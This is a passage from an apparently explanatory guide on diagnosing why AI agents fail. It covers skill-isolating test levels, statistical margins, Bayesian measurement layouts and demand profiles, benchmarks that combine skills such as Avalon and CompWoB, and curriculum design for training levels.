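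Agentick's categories also isolate skills less strictly than the levels described so far. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored highest in the memory category, at 0.413, although it received only the current observation at each step, with no record of earlier ones, so an agent can evidently earn a good part of that score without memory. One of the category's four tasks, in which the agent must pass up nearby decoys for a distant goal, doesn't obviously require memory. Berseth describes the categories as overlapping groupings for diagnosis, not as a validated list of mental abilities.

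The difficulty settings change several things together, such as grid size, number of objects and episode length. Average success for four representative agents fell from 55% at the easiest setting to 17% at the hardest. In bsuite, a drop like that would point to one cause, but here a developer would have to vary the grid, the objects and the time limit separately to find the cause.

### When the agent has the skill and still fails

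The language models tested in the Animal-AI arena in 2024 moved by writing short scripts, such as a command to turn 180 degrees or go forward ten units. They received only one picture after each script finished, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss food directly to its side. Mecattaf and colleagues also saw models line up almost correctly, slide past the food and have to turn back. The models could use at most 30 scripts per episode, while the children steered continuously and had only the arena's time limit.

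Some of those failures therefore had little to do with understanding the physical world, though it is hard to tell how many. Mecattaf and colleagues gave the models an illustrated example of a successful episode. It made no notable difference overall on the first three categories, although GPT-4o improved on two of them. Showing a model how the controls work doesn't make them any finer, so this result doesn't rule out the controls as a cause of failure.

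Newer models have done far better on related tests. *CheeseBench* (2026) gives language models tasks modelled on laboratory experiments with rodents. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7% of trials, compared with a reference average of 78.9% for the animals. It solved the radial maze every time, while the best open-weight model solved it 10% of the time. CheeseBench presents the tasks in three formats and, for each task, counts the model's score in its best format. This makes an unsuitable format less likely to hide a skill, but it also makes a lucky high score more likely.

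An agent can fail a task because its observations lack the information the task requires. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues built a task in which the agent presses a button to release food. Their rule-following agent senses objects with rays that detect the button but not which of its sides to press. It did no better than chance, and better rules for approaching the button would not have helped it choose the correct side.

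With language models, the harness (the prompts and code around the model) can greatly affect scores. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 on Agentick when it had to answer with an action immediately and 0.228 on the same levels when the prompt let it reason first. It also scored higher with a map made of text characters (0.228) than with a description in sentences (0.181). Berseth also gave GPT-5 mini only the current observation, so its failures on memory tasks don't show that it would forget things if it had a record of earlier steps.

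A breakdown by skill can mislead. BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, includes five BabyAI tasks and four MiniHack tasks. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the model reads text such as "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward" and scores either 0 or 100 on each attempt. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) used a text version of BabyAI with 250 missions. Jev completed half of the missions that required going to an object, 2% of those that required putting one object next to another, and 20.8% of all missions.

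Jev's record of actions suggests that it got stuck in loops, a more basic fault than being unable to carry and place objects. Those figures alone can't distinguish between the two faults. Jev moved forward on 64% of its steps, and after the first step of a mission 96% of those moves ran into a wall or an object. The view then stayed the same, so Jev received the same input and tried to go forward again. It chose the same action as a reference program 52% of the time on the first step of a mission, but only 7% of the time from the seventh step on. Placing an object takes more steps than walking to one, which gives an agent more chances to get stuck. Adding BALROG's instructions raised the overall rate to 25.6%, but most of the loops remained.

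Time limits are harder to decide on, because speed is sometimes part of the skill being tested. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pauses 34 browser games while the model decides what to do, so that the score reflects the quality of its decisions rather than their speed. In a separate version, the games keep running while the model decides. Models can act either through raw keyboard and mouse commands or through named actions such as "jump", which helps to distinguish a bad plan from a badly placed click.

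Even the strongest agents of late 2026 solve fewer tasks when they have to act in real time. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) includes 54 tasks with both a standard and a real-time test. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of the standard tests and 17 of the real-time ones. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 15 to 5, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 10 to 4. A developer building a robot that has to catch falling objects should count the slower answers as failures, but the standard test is the better guide to whether an agent can work out where an object will land.

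## Working out which skill is missing

Suppose an agent passes only 15% of the combined key, door and lava levels. On isolated levels, it passes 95% of the key levels, 20% of the door levels and 90% of the lava levels. The door is clearly the weak point. The agent will rarely reach a goal behind a door, so handling lava better would barely change its combined score. The three isolated rates multiply to 17%, close to the 15% it achieved, so there is no sign of another large fault. But the scores don't show why the agent fails at doors.

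### Why an agent might fail at the door

In the door levels, the agent starts at the door with the key in hand. If it fails, it may not recognize locked doors, or it may never have learned that the toggle action opens them. It may also have learned to open doors only right after picking up a key, because every door in its training came at that point.

Of the seven actions, toggle opens the locked door, two turn the agent away from it, and the other four do nothing while the agent faces it. An agent that acts at random therefore has a one in three chance of opening the door before it first turns away, and it may turn back and open it later. The trained agent does worse than that, so its policy must favour some other action, such as walking into the door or turning round to look for a key. A few recordings will show which action it favours.

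If the agent turns round, the developer can put the key on the floor beside it instead of in its hand. Suppose the pass rate then rises to 90%. This would mean that the agent can open doors and that the original door levels were misleading. But the agent also picks up the key first in the combined levels, and it still fails most of them. The combined levels must therefore contain a difficulty that none of the isolated levels tests, such as finding the way from the key to the door, and the close match between 17% and 15% was a coincidence.

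The agent would also score 20% if the doors came in five colours and it opened only the yellow ones. A developer who records the colour, position and distance of the objects in every level can sort the failures by each of these.

### How many levels a claim needs

An agent that passes 40 of 50 levels has a pass rate of 80%, but another 50 levels from the same generator would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin of error is

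margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the pass rate and n the number of levels. For 80% on 50 levels this gives 11 points, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. Halving the margin takes four times as many levels, and a margin of 5 points takes about 246.

Detecting a large difference between skills takes far fewer levels than detecting a small one. With 50 levels of each kind, the 70-point gap between the lava and door scores has a margin of about 14 points, so the agent is clearly worse at doors. The 5-point gap between the key and lava scores has a margin of about 10 points, so the agent may well be better at lava than at keys. Even an agent that passes all 50 levels of one kind could have a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

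These figures assume that each level is a separate draw from the generator. Fifty runs on one layout show how reliable the agent is on that layout, but very little about how reliable it is on others.

### Estimating several skills at once

Isolated levels are not always available. John Burden and colleagues describe a way to estimate several skills from mixed levels in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. They call their model of how levels and skills produce a result a measurement layout. It has four ingredients:

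- A demand is a property of the level that makes it harder, such as the distance to the food.
- A capability, or ability, is how much of a demand the agent can handle, in the same units.
- A bias is a tendency that helps on some levels and hurts on others, such as a habit of turning right.
- Noise is the part of the agent's results that nothing else in the model explains.

Linking functions turn these into a chance of passing. For a demand that comes in degrees, the usual one is a logistic function of ability minus demand:

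chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − demand))

The model gives an agent a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the level's demand, 88% when its ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when it is 2 units lower. For a feature that is either present or absent, such as lava, the chance is the agent's lava ability (between 0 and 1) if there is lava and 1 if there is none. The model multiplies the chances together when one skill cannot make up for another, as when an agent can walk to the food but can't see it.

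In this example, an agent has to walk 3 metres to food that has been out of sight for 3 seconds. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that its navigation ability is either 5 metres or 1 metre, and its memory either 5 seconds or 1 second. The four possible profiles start out equally likely. An agent with both high abilities passes with probability 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78. With only one high ability, the probability is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.10, and with neither it is 0.01.

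The agent fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each profile by the chance that an agent with that profile would fail, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The agent then passes a second level, where the food is equally far away but always in view, so that only navigation matters. The table shows the probabilities after each of these results, and after one more failure and one more pass on levels of the same two kinds.

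| Profile | At the start | After the failure | After the pass | After one more of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good navigation, good memory | 25% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Good navigation, poor memory | 25% | 30% | 65% | 91% |
| Poor navigation, good memory | 25% | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| Poor navigation, poor memory | 25% | 33% | 10% | 2% |

The first failure makes it unlikely that both abilities are good but doesn't show which one is poor. The result on the level with visible food helps distinguish between them. Burden and colleagues call this triangulation. Their model lets each ability take any value within a range, so a computer has to draw thousands of possible ability profiles in proportion to how well they fit the results. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is.

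### Sixty-eight competition entrants

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition, using 69 of its simpler levels. The demands were the size and distance of the food and whether it was in front of the agent, behind it or to one side. From each agent's passes and failures, they estimated its navigation, vision, left or right bias, and noise. The table shows the estimates for four agents, with one standard deviation after each ±. A positive bias means a tendency to go right.

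| Entrant | Levels passed | Navigation (0 to 5.3) | Vision (0 to 1.9) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirbrainNM | 54% | 1.50 ± 0.70 | 1.32 ± 0.40 | 0.23 ± 0.80 |
| daydayup | 52% | 3.48 ± 1.26 | 0.74 ± 0.46 | 0.08 ± 0.98 |
| Thursday | 30% | 0.71 ± 0.50 | 0.34 ± 0.29 | 1.14 ± 0.76 |
| MadStorks | 28% | 0.39 ± 0.33 | 0.32 ± 0.27 | 0.19 ± 0.79 |

The agents AirbrainNM and daydayup passed nearly the same number of levels, but AirbrainNM seems to have trouble with distant food and daydayup with small food. Burden and colleagues also report that Thursday navigates much better than MadStorks, but that its strong bias to the right cancels the advantage.

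Their own error figures make that comparison uncertain. The two navigation estimates differ by 0.32, with an uncertainty of about 0.6 on the difference, and the biases differ by 0.95, with an uncertainty of about 1.1. The contrast between AirbrainNM and daydayup is better supported, but it is still less than two standard deviations on either skill. 69 results are not many for estimating four quantities per agent.

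To test the profiles' predictions, Burden and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the levels and estimated each profile from the rest. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of a pass and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The profiles predicted better than the agent's overall pass rate for agents that passed between 20% and 70% of the levels. The overall rate is already hard to improve on when an agent passes or fails nearly every level.

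### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition entrants, so Burden and colleagues also built 30 artificial agents and simulated their results on 2,188 levels from an object-permanence battery. They split into two teams, one that wrote the agents and one that saw only the results and had to work out what each agent could do. The second team used a layout with seven abilities (object permanence, memory, vision, walking on flat ground, and handling lava, ramps and platforms) plus a side bias and noise.

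Team B described about 75% of the agents correctly. It did best with agents that had one specific weakness. Agent 6, for example, passed 95% of levels without lava and 10% of those with it, and Team B estimated its lava ability at 0.08. Agent 2 had a 50% chance of passing any level, whatever was in it, and Team B estimated its noise at 0.98 out of 1. Their overall pass rates were 53% and 50%, so it would be hard to tell the two agents apart from those totals alone.

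The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 0.15 for memory to 0.38 for ramps, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.28 for object permanence, but only 0.13 among the 13 agents whose behaviour depended entirely on things in Team B's layout.

Team B missed both "fraudsters", which relied on the shortcut of going to where they had last seen the food. This shortcut fails only on some of the levels with rolling food, and just 36 of the 586 levels that tested object permanence were of that type. One fraudster passed 99% of all levels. The evidence against it was in the other 1%, which has little effect on a model that gives every level equal weight. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore make many levels on which that shortcut fails.

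The profiles predicted results on unseen levels better than the overall pass rate did for 21 of the 30 agents, equally well for four and worse for five. For agent 6, the profile's Brier score was 0.067, compared with 0.250 for the overall pass rate.

Agent 23 had object permanence in the cup tasks but not in the other tasks. Team B's layout had no entry for the type of task. Because the cup levels were the only object-permanence levels without platforms, Team B concluded that the agent had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms. The profile was wrong about the platforms but predicted the agent's results almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.012. The two explanations lead to the same predictions as long as the other tasks always include platforms and the cup tasks never do. Only a new level, such as a cup task with a platform, would show which is right.

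### Demand profiles since 2025

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, applied measurement layouts to the Melting Pot contest, in which teams entered agents for 51 social scenarios. They used labels showing whether each scenario required skills such as reciprocity or following a convention. Some low-scoring entries were better at these two skills than some high-scoring ones. The top entries stood out mainly where no cooperation was required, and the winner used a hand-written policy fitted to each environment. Ranking by total score therefore partly rewarded something other than cooperation.

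These profiles have weaknesses too. Some demands occurred in only a few scenarios, and others always occurred together, so Tešić and colleagues dropped the duplicates. They interpreted profiles only for entries whose scores the model predicted reasonably well. Their test data consisted of further episodes from the same scenarios, so it is unclear how well the profiles would predict performance in unfamiliar ones.

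For language models, questions take the place of levels. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then tested 15 models. The best was OpenAI's o1, which newer models have since surpassed. A model's ability on a scale is the rating at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher. Llama-3.1-405B's ability in natural science was 4.3.

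To show how a profile is used, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2. If a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is only 2 where the question demands 4. A percentage score doesn't allow this inference because it depends on which questions the test includes. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the same project, a single model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another that demands more.

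Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate the chance of a correct answer from a question's demand ratings. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but fell further behind as the questions became less familiar. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new material. However, the predictions came from these programs rather than from the 18 abilities, so the results support the profiles as explanations only indirectly.

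The ratings also show how rarely existing benchmarks isolate a skill. In a 2026 review of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, found that nine measured none of the skills they were meant to measure.

### Who chooses the skills

In all these studies, the researchers decide in advance which skills exist. If they leave one out, the model will attribute that skill's effects to something else. For example, Agent 8 in the object-permanence study failed 90% of levels where a bright green wall hid the food. Team B, whose layout did not include colour, reported a slight weakness with lava.

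Burden and colleagues recommend building a layout in stages. If the estimates remain very uncertain, either there are too few levels or the layout lacks an important ability or bias. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial list of skills matters little, provided researchers check its predictions and keep the skills that prove useful. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to predict scores, but less convincing for a developer who wants to know what to repair, because agent 23's profile passed the prediction check even though its explanation was false.

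The main alternative is to use a statistical method such as factor analysis to infer the skills from the scores of many models. The ADeLe Team points out that different studies of this kind on language models have found one, two and three underlying skills. One reason is that these methods detect only differences between models. If every model in the sample can open doors, or if none can, door opening will not appear as a skill. A list of skills chosen in advance avoids this problem and also works for a single agent.

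The choice of linking function can also change the answer a great deal. Suppose an agent is 3 units above one demand and 1 unit below another. If strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other, it makes sense to average the two margins, which gives a 73% chance of passing. If the weaker skill decides the result, the chance is 27%. Multiplying the chances of meeting each demand gives 26%. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a formula with an adjustable setting that ranges from averaging the margins to using only the weakest skill. They chose the setting by testing how well it recovered the abilities of synthetic agents. But the makers of a synthetic agent decide how it combines its skills, so this test can't show how a real agent combines them.

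The data also limit the list of skills. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 19,535 questions, starting with 18 skills. They dropped two because language models gave conflicting ratings of how much of each skill a question needed. They merged the other 16 into eight because difficult questions tended to need several of the skills at once. Similarly, if every level contains both keys and doors, no calculation can separate an agent's skill with keys from its skill with doors. A developer who can make new levels can take a few minutes to draw one with a door and no key to find.

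Using language models to rate questions for language models also looks circular. Prunty and colleagues reply that the raters only apply guides that people wrote, and that earlier work found that such raters agreed well with human experts. The problem hardly arises with levels, because a program can count the tiles between the agent and the door.

A more basic objection is that an agent may not have separate, human-like skills for things like doors or memory, only a network that responds well to some situations and badly to others. Burden and colleagues answer that they use the layouts to describe what a task demands, not how the agent works inside. On this reading, a lava ability of 0.08 means only that the agent usually fails when there is lava. This is a fair answer, but it makes the result more modest than the word "ability" suggests. The number may help predict failures on similar levels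 without identifying anything a developer could fix.

Developers can test a diagnosis by training the agent on the skill they think it lacks. In the key, door and lava example, they could train the agent on door levels alone until it passes 95% of them, then run the combined levels again. If the combined score stays near 15%, the agent has a problem besides the door.

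## Levels that combine skills

Suppose the extra training on doors works, and the agent now passes 90% of the levels in each isolated set (keys, doors and lava) but only 40% of the combined levels. Some drop is normal, because a combined level gives the agent three chances to fail instead of one. Before looking for a fault, the developer has to work out how large a drop to expect from the isolated scores.

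### What the isolated scores predict

If success at each skill is independent of success at the others, the chance of passing all three is the product of the three rates:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

A combined score of 40% needs further explanation, though one near 73% would not. With 50 levels of each kind, the 33-point shortfall has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

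Failures of different skills are often not independent, because one cause can affect several skills on the same level. If an agent fails every level with grey walls and passes all others, and one level in ten has grey walls, it scores 90% on each of three skills alone and 90% on levels that combine them. If the three kinds of failure never occur on the same level, each spoils a different tenth of the combined levels, and the combined score is 70%. So if each skill still works 90% of the time in the combined levels, the score must lie between 70% and 90%. A score of 40% means that at least one skill works less often there than it does alone.

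This reasoning assumes that the isolated levels resemble the matching parts of the combined levels. If the gap in the lava is three tiles wide in the isolated levels and one tile wide in the combined ones, the 90% is the wrong number to multiply. A tighter step limit in the combined levels would also lower the score, even if the agent had no trouble combining skills, and a shortcut past one of the obstacles would raise it.

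### Faults that appear only in combination

Recordings can show where the sequence breaks. Suppose that in 100 combined levels the agent picks up the key in 90, opens the door in 45 and reaches the goal in 40. Once it has the key, it opens the door only half the time, compared with 90% on the isolated levels. Once through the door, it crosses the lava 89% of the time, about as often as on the isolated levels. Something therefore goes wrong between the key and the door. The three rates (0.90, 0.50 and 0.89) multiply to the measured 40%, without assuming that the steps are independent.

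The developer can then make levels that test possible causes:

| Fault | What the agent might do | A level that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next skill | Go to the locked door before fetching the key | The key and the door are a few steps away on opposite sides, both in view, so only the order matters |
| Remembering progress | Return to a switch it has already pressed | A switch opens a gate that is out of sight; in the control level, the switch also lights a lamp that stays in view |
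| Starting from an unfamiliar position | Leave the doorway in a row where no lava level ever started, and walk into the lava | The lava level, with the agent starting where it usually stands after opening the door |
| Accumulated error | Waste a few steps at each stage until time runs out | Two, three or four identical lava strips in a row; at 90% per strip the baseline is 81%, 73% and 66%, and a faster fall suggests that errors build up |

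*One Word, Different Action* (2026), a benchmark of instructions for robots, measures "conditional composition success", which scores a combined instruction only if the model has already got each part right separately. Three of the four language models tested still failed some of these combinations, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed none. This measure is more direct than multiplying the average success rates for the parts, but it works best for models that give the same answer every time. An agent that passes each part 90% of the time may pass every part once and then fail the combination through ordinary unreliability.

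### Avalon's islands

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) has 16 basic tasks and four that combine skills, all set in a three-dimensional survival game. The agent controls a head and two hands and looks for food on an island. Its reward is the change in its energy, which increases when it eats and decreases when a predator attacks it or it falls too far. All 20 tasks have the same rules, actions and reward, and differ only in their islands. A low score on a combined task therefore can't come from unfamiliar controls or a new scoring rule.

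Each basic task has a generator that shapes the land so that the agent usually needs one skill to reach the food. The climbing generator puts food only where the agent must climb to reach it. The jumping generator surrounds the food or the agent with a chasm that is narrow enough to jump at only one place. Most basic tasks also remove other difficulties by using an apple as the food, which needs no preparation, and letting the agent see where it is by turning on the spot.

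To combine skills, the generator puts one ring of obstacles inside another, so an agent may have to jump a chasm and then climb a cliff to reach the same apple. The four combined tasks are:

- **Navigate.** The fruit is visible from the start, behind up to four basic obstacles.
- **Find.** The obstacles are similar, but the fruit may be out of sight.
- **Gather.** The agent has to find several pieces of fruit.
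- **Survive.** Fruit, prey and predators are scattered over the island, and the agent may not have to pass any particular obstacle.

Albrecht and colleagues trained three kinds of agent on only the basic tasks: PPO, IMPALA (another common reinforcement learning method) and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world. They tested each agent on 50 fixed islands per task. Thirty-two people played the same islands in virtual reality. A score of 1 matches the human average, and a score of 0 matches a random agent.

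| Task | PPO, 50 million steps | DreamerV2, 50 million steps | IMPALA, 50 million steps | IMPALA, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| Jump | 0.220 | 0.234 | 0.309 | 0.287 |
| Climb | 0.193 | 0.227 | 0.229 | 0.332 |
| Open (doors) | 0.055 | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Throw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All 16 basic tasks** | 0.202 | 0.244 | 0.247 | 0.274 |
| Navigate | 0 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
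| Find | 0.002 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Gather | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.032 |
| Survive | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.085 |
| **All four combined tasks** | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.042 |

The best agent's score fell from 0.274 on the basic tasks to 0.042 on the combined ones. Weak basic skills alone could explain scores this low. Most islands have one piece of food, so a score is roughly a pass rate. The agent scored 0.287 at jumping and 0.332 at climbing, so the product baseline is about 0.10 for an island that requires both, and about 0.01 if there is also a locked door. The agent's score of 0.040 on Navigate lies between the two. The calculation is rough because the combined islands also differ in size and terrain. To detect a separate fault in combining skills, researchers would need an agent that was good at the basic tasks.

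No agent ever succeeded at throwing, defined as killing prey with a rock, so the baseline for any level that requires throwing is zero, regardless of the agent's other skills.

### Passing a basic task without the skill

Some agents unexpectedly learned to open doors by grabbing the latch and jumping, instead of lifting it by hand. Albrecht and colleagues point out that such an agent can open doors reliably without necessarily understanding them. This trick may stop working in a combined level. If a low ceiling prevented the jump, for instance, the developer would see an agent that opened doors well in isolation fail to open one. A level containing only a door under a low ceiling would be a good test for the trick.

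The easiest islands also don't always require the skill being tested. In the bridge-building task, the log sometimes already lies across the chasm, and at low difficulty an agent can sometimes reach the food without fighting the predator that guards it. The test islands range from the easiest setting to the hardest, so a bridge-building score of 0.095 may come largely from islands where the agent had little building to do. Scores at each difficulty would show how much of the total came from islands that required the skill.

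### Does practice on the parts carry over?

Albrecht and colleagues also trained IMPALA on different sets of tasks, for 50 million steps each. Training on the 16 basic tasks gave a score of 0.027 on the combined tasks, training on all 20 tasks gave 0.016, and training on only the four combined tasks gave 0.002. The first two scores each have an uncertainty of about 0.006, so the agent trained without any combined tasks did at least as well on them as the agent trained on all 20, but not clearly better. It also scored higher on the basic tasks, with 0.247 compared to 0.188.

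Albrecht and colleagues suspect that the combined tasks were too hard to learn from. As in Deep Sea, the agent would almost never have reached the reward. The same problem affects even the basic tasks. All the agents in the table trained on a curriculum that started each task at its easiest setting and made it slightly harder after a success or easier after a failure. Without this curriculum, IMPALA scored 0.001 on eating and zero on everything else, no better than chance.

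Practising one skill at a time didn't work well either. On eight of the basic tasks, including climbing and avoiding predators, an agent trained only on the task being tested scored zero, while an agent trained on all 16 tasks made some progress. Learning to walk to food and eat it presumably made the harder tasks learnable. Hunting was an exception, where the agent scored 0.250 after training only on hunting and 0.071 after training on all 16 tasks.

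Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, found a case where practice on the parts did not carry over. They built 65 imitation websites and 369 tasks made from 37 small interactions, such as setting a filter with a slider. Across ten agents, the average success rate on tasks with one interaction was 62%. On tasks with n interactions, it was within 3.8 points of the product baseline, 0.62ⁿ, at every length.

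An agent can get much better at single interactions without getting much better at full tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, mainly on recordings of single interactions. On websites it had not seen, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 80.3% on single interactions, but only from 38.7% to 39.2% on full tasks. Most of the practice episodes had ended after one interaction, and after training the model often stopped before finishing the full task.

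Adding a planner fixed much of this. An untrained copy of the same model broke each task into short instructions, and the trained model carried them out one at a time. The trained model's success on full tasks rose to 58.1%, compared with 45.2% for an untrained model directed by the planner, so the practice had helped. But the trained model could not decide for itself what to do next, and preventing it from stopping early did not help.

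Avalon's basic tasks may have avoided this problem because they end the same way as the combined ones, with the agent eating, so an agent that has just crossed a chasm still has a reason to keep going. The isolated key level described earlier ends as soon as the agent picks up the key. That is fine for a test, but an agent trained on the level never practises doing anything while holding the key. A training level would probably work better if it kept the goal square and had an unlocked door on the way to it.

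### Chained tasks on web pages

The best-known early test of combined skills for language models is CompWoB, introduced in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 50 tasks uses "and then" to join two to eight simple web tasks from an older collection. For example, the agent might have to tick some checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog box. It fails the whole task if it gets any part wrong.

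Agents that prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 averaged a 94.0% success rate on the simple tasks. On the combined tasks, prompted agents using mostly GPT-3.5 averaged 24.9%, and the best result with GPT-4 was 56.0%. Smaller models fine-tuned on the simple tasks fell less, from 85.4% to 54.8%.

At 94% per task, the product baseline is 88% for two tasks, 83% for three and 61% even for eight. Most CompWoB tasks combine only two or three, so the baseline is far above the prompted agents' score. Unlike the Avalon results, this gap is strong evidence of a problem beyond weak basic skills. The prompts may be partly responsible, because they contained worked examples of simple tasks but none of complete combinations. However, an agent whose prompt included examples of both of the first two parts still succeeded only 28.7% of the time.

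The agents often skipped a necessary step. Furuta and colleagues also rewrote the instructions in reverse, from "do A and then B" to "do B after doing A". The tasks and their required order stayed the same, but success fell from 24.9% to 18.0% for the prompted agents and from 54.8% to 31.0% for the fine-tuned ones. Many failures must therefore have come from working out the sequence rather than carrying out the steps. The product of the success rates on the individual tasks still helped predict which combinations would be hard, with a correlation of 0.69 between predicted and actual success.

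*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended CompWoB with 600 tasks that each put three to eight components on one page. The small model Qwen3-8B solved 85% of the tasks with three components and 19% of those with eight. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, fell from 97% to 46%. If the models had handled each component as reliably in the eight-component tasks as in the three-component ones, Qwen3-8B would have solved about 65% of the eight-component tasks and GPT-4o-mini about 92%.

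Li and colleagues then had the models split each page into parts, with a smaller goal for each. The models tried actions on the parts and used their successful attempts as examples when they returned to the full page. With eight components, success rose to 61% and 88%, close to the 65% and 92% that the baseline predicts. The models evidently had the skills but failed to apply them on a crowded page. The method also lets a model check its actions and retry, so the smaller view may not explain all of the improvement.

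### How far newer models have narrowed the gap

Short chains of simple tasks have become much easier for agents. In 2023, GPT-3.5 agents failed about three quarters of CompWoB's tasks, but on its 2026 extension even small models solved most tasks with three components. Longer chains and harder tasks are still difficult.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 180 tasks, including debugging code, processing data and scheduling. The tasks belong to 30 families, each built around one procedure. Three tasks in each family let the agent learn the procedure, and a composition task requires it to combine the procedure with other skills. Without notes from earlier attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks and 30.0% of the composition tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 43.3% and 23.3%. The averages for all ten models were 40% and 22%.

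An agent that succeeds 40% of the time at each of two independent skills would be expected to solve only 16% of the tasks that need both, so the overall drop is not evidence that combining skills is especially hard. The differences between models are also uncertain, because there are only 30 composition tasks and a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 16 points. The difficulty looks more real in data processing, where agents solved 70% of the tasks that contained a tempting but wrong shortcut and only 4.5% of the composition tasks. In communication and scheduling they solved no composition tasks. But each kind of work has only five composition tasks, so a few unusually hard ones could explain these results.

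Lei and colleagues also let the agents write reusable instructions from what they had learned. These instructions had no consistent effect on combinations. Under one method, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped to 20.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. Giving agents condensed records of their earlier attempts worked best on average, at 25.7%, perhaps because the written instructions left out details that mattered later.

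Agents can also complete much of a long task without finishing it. In the browser games that Ouyang and colleagues used, the best agent got 42% of the way to its targets on average but reached only 21% of them, while a novice human player reached 55% of them. In research tasks, an agent may fail even after collecting everything it needs. *WebAggregator* (2025) reports that accuracy rose only modestly when agents had visited every source needed for the answer, because they still had to combine the information.

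Training directly on combinations can help a model that already has the basic skills. *CompoWorld* (2026), by the AllSpark Team, generates tasks that link simulated services such as email, calendars and databases. The agent has to get information from one service to use in another. It also has to return to at least one service because an earlier answer is out of date, which tests whether it tracks changes. After training on about 4,000 of these tasks and recorded solutions, the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B improved from 10.3% to 32.3% on AutomationBench, a separate test of automated workflows. GPT-5.4 scored 27.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 25.5%.

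In Avalon, by contrast, time spent on combined tasks did not help. The Qwen model started with far more ability and also learned from partial successes. *CompoWorld* gives credit for each condition an attempt meets, with more weight on conditions that most attempts miss, such as sending the final notification. An Avalon agent that passes two obstacles out of three gets no credit for them.

These scores don't establish how well the strongest models of late 2026 combine skills, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 have both been superseded. Some test designers already require combinations. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 collection of interactive puzzles, excludes environments with only one mechanic. Developers can learn more about their own agent by rerunning both the isolated and combined levels after each change of model, because an agent can improve at individual skills while its combined score barely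 changes.

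## Choosing which levels to train on, and in what order

The order of training levels matters most when reward is rare, because an agent that fails every attempt has nothing to learn from. In Avalon, for example, agents learned almost nothing without a curriculum that started with easy levels.

Levels that the agent always passes also teach it little, apart from quicker routes. The useful levels are those it passes only some of the time, and these change as it improves. An untrained agent has almost no chance of passing the nine-by-nine key, door and lava level, but if it starts one step from the goal, it will often get there by accident. Once it does so reliably, the developer can move the start to the far side of the lava, then to the door, and finally to the room with the key. From each new start, the agent has to learn one more stretch before it reaches a position it can already handle.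 If the developer used these starts in the opposite order, the agent would probably earn no reward until the last stage.

### Five stages of the button task

The Animal-AI button task, in which the agent presses a button to release food, has a hand-made curriculum of this kind. The button is at one side of the arena, with walls around it that force the agent to approach from the front. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues started the agent close to the button and moved it away in five stages:

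1. Directly in front of the button, about 3 units away, where the agent is likely to press it by accident
2. About 9 units away
3. In the middle of the arena, about 19 units away
4. At a random point on a line across the middle
5. At a random point anywhere in the arena, which is the full task

Each stage lasted 400,000 steps and also included the starting positions from all earlier stages. The comparison agents trained on the full task for all 2 million steps.

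Without the curriculum, PPO never learned to press the button. With it, PPO succeeded from some positions, but over 100 test episodes it did not score significantly better than a random agent. Dreamer-v3 learned the task with or without the curriculum, but did significantly better with it.

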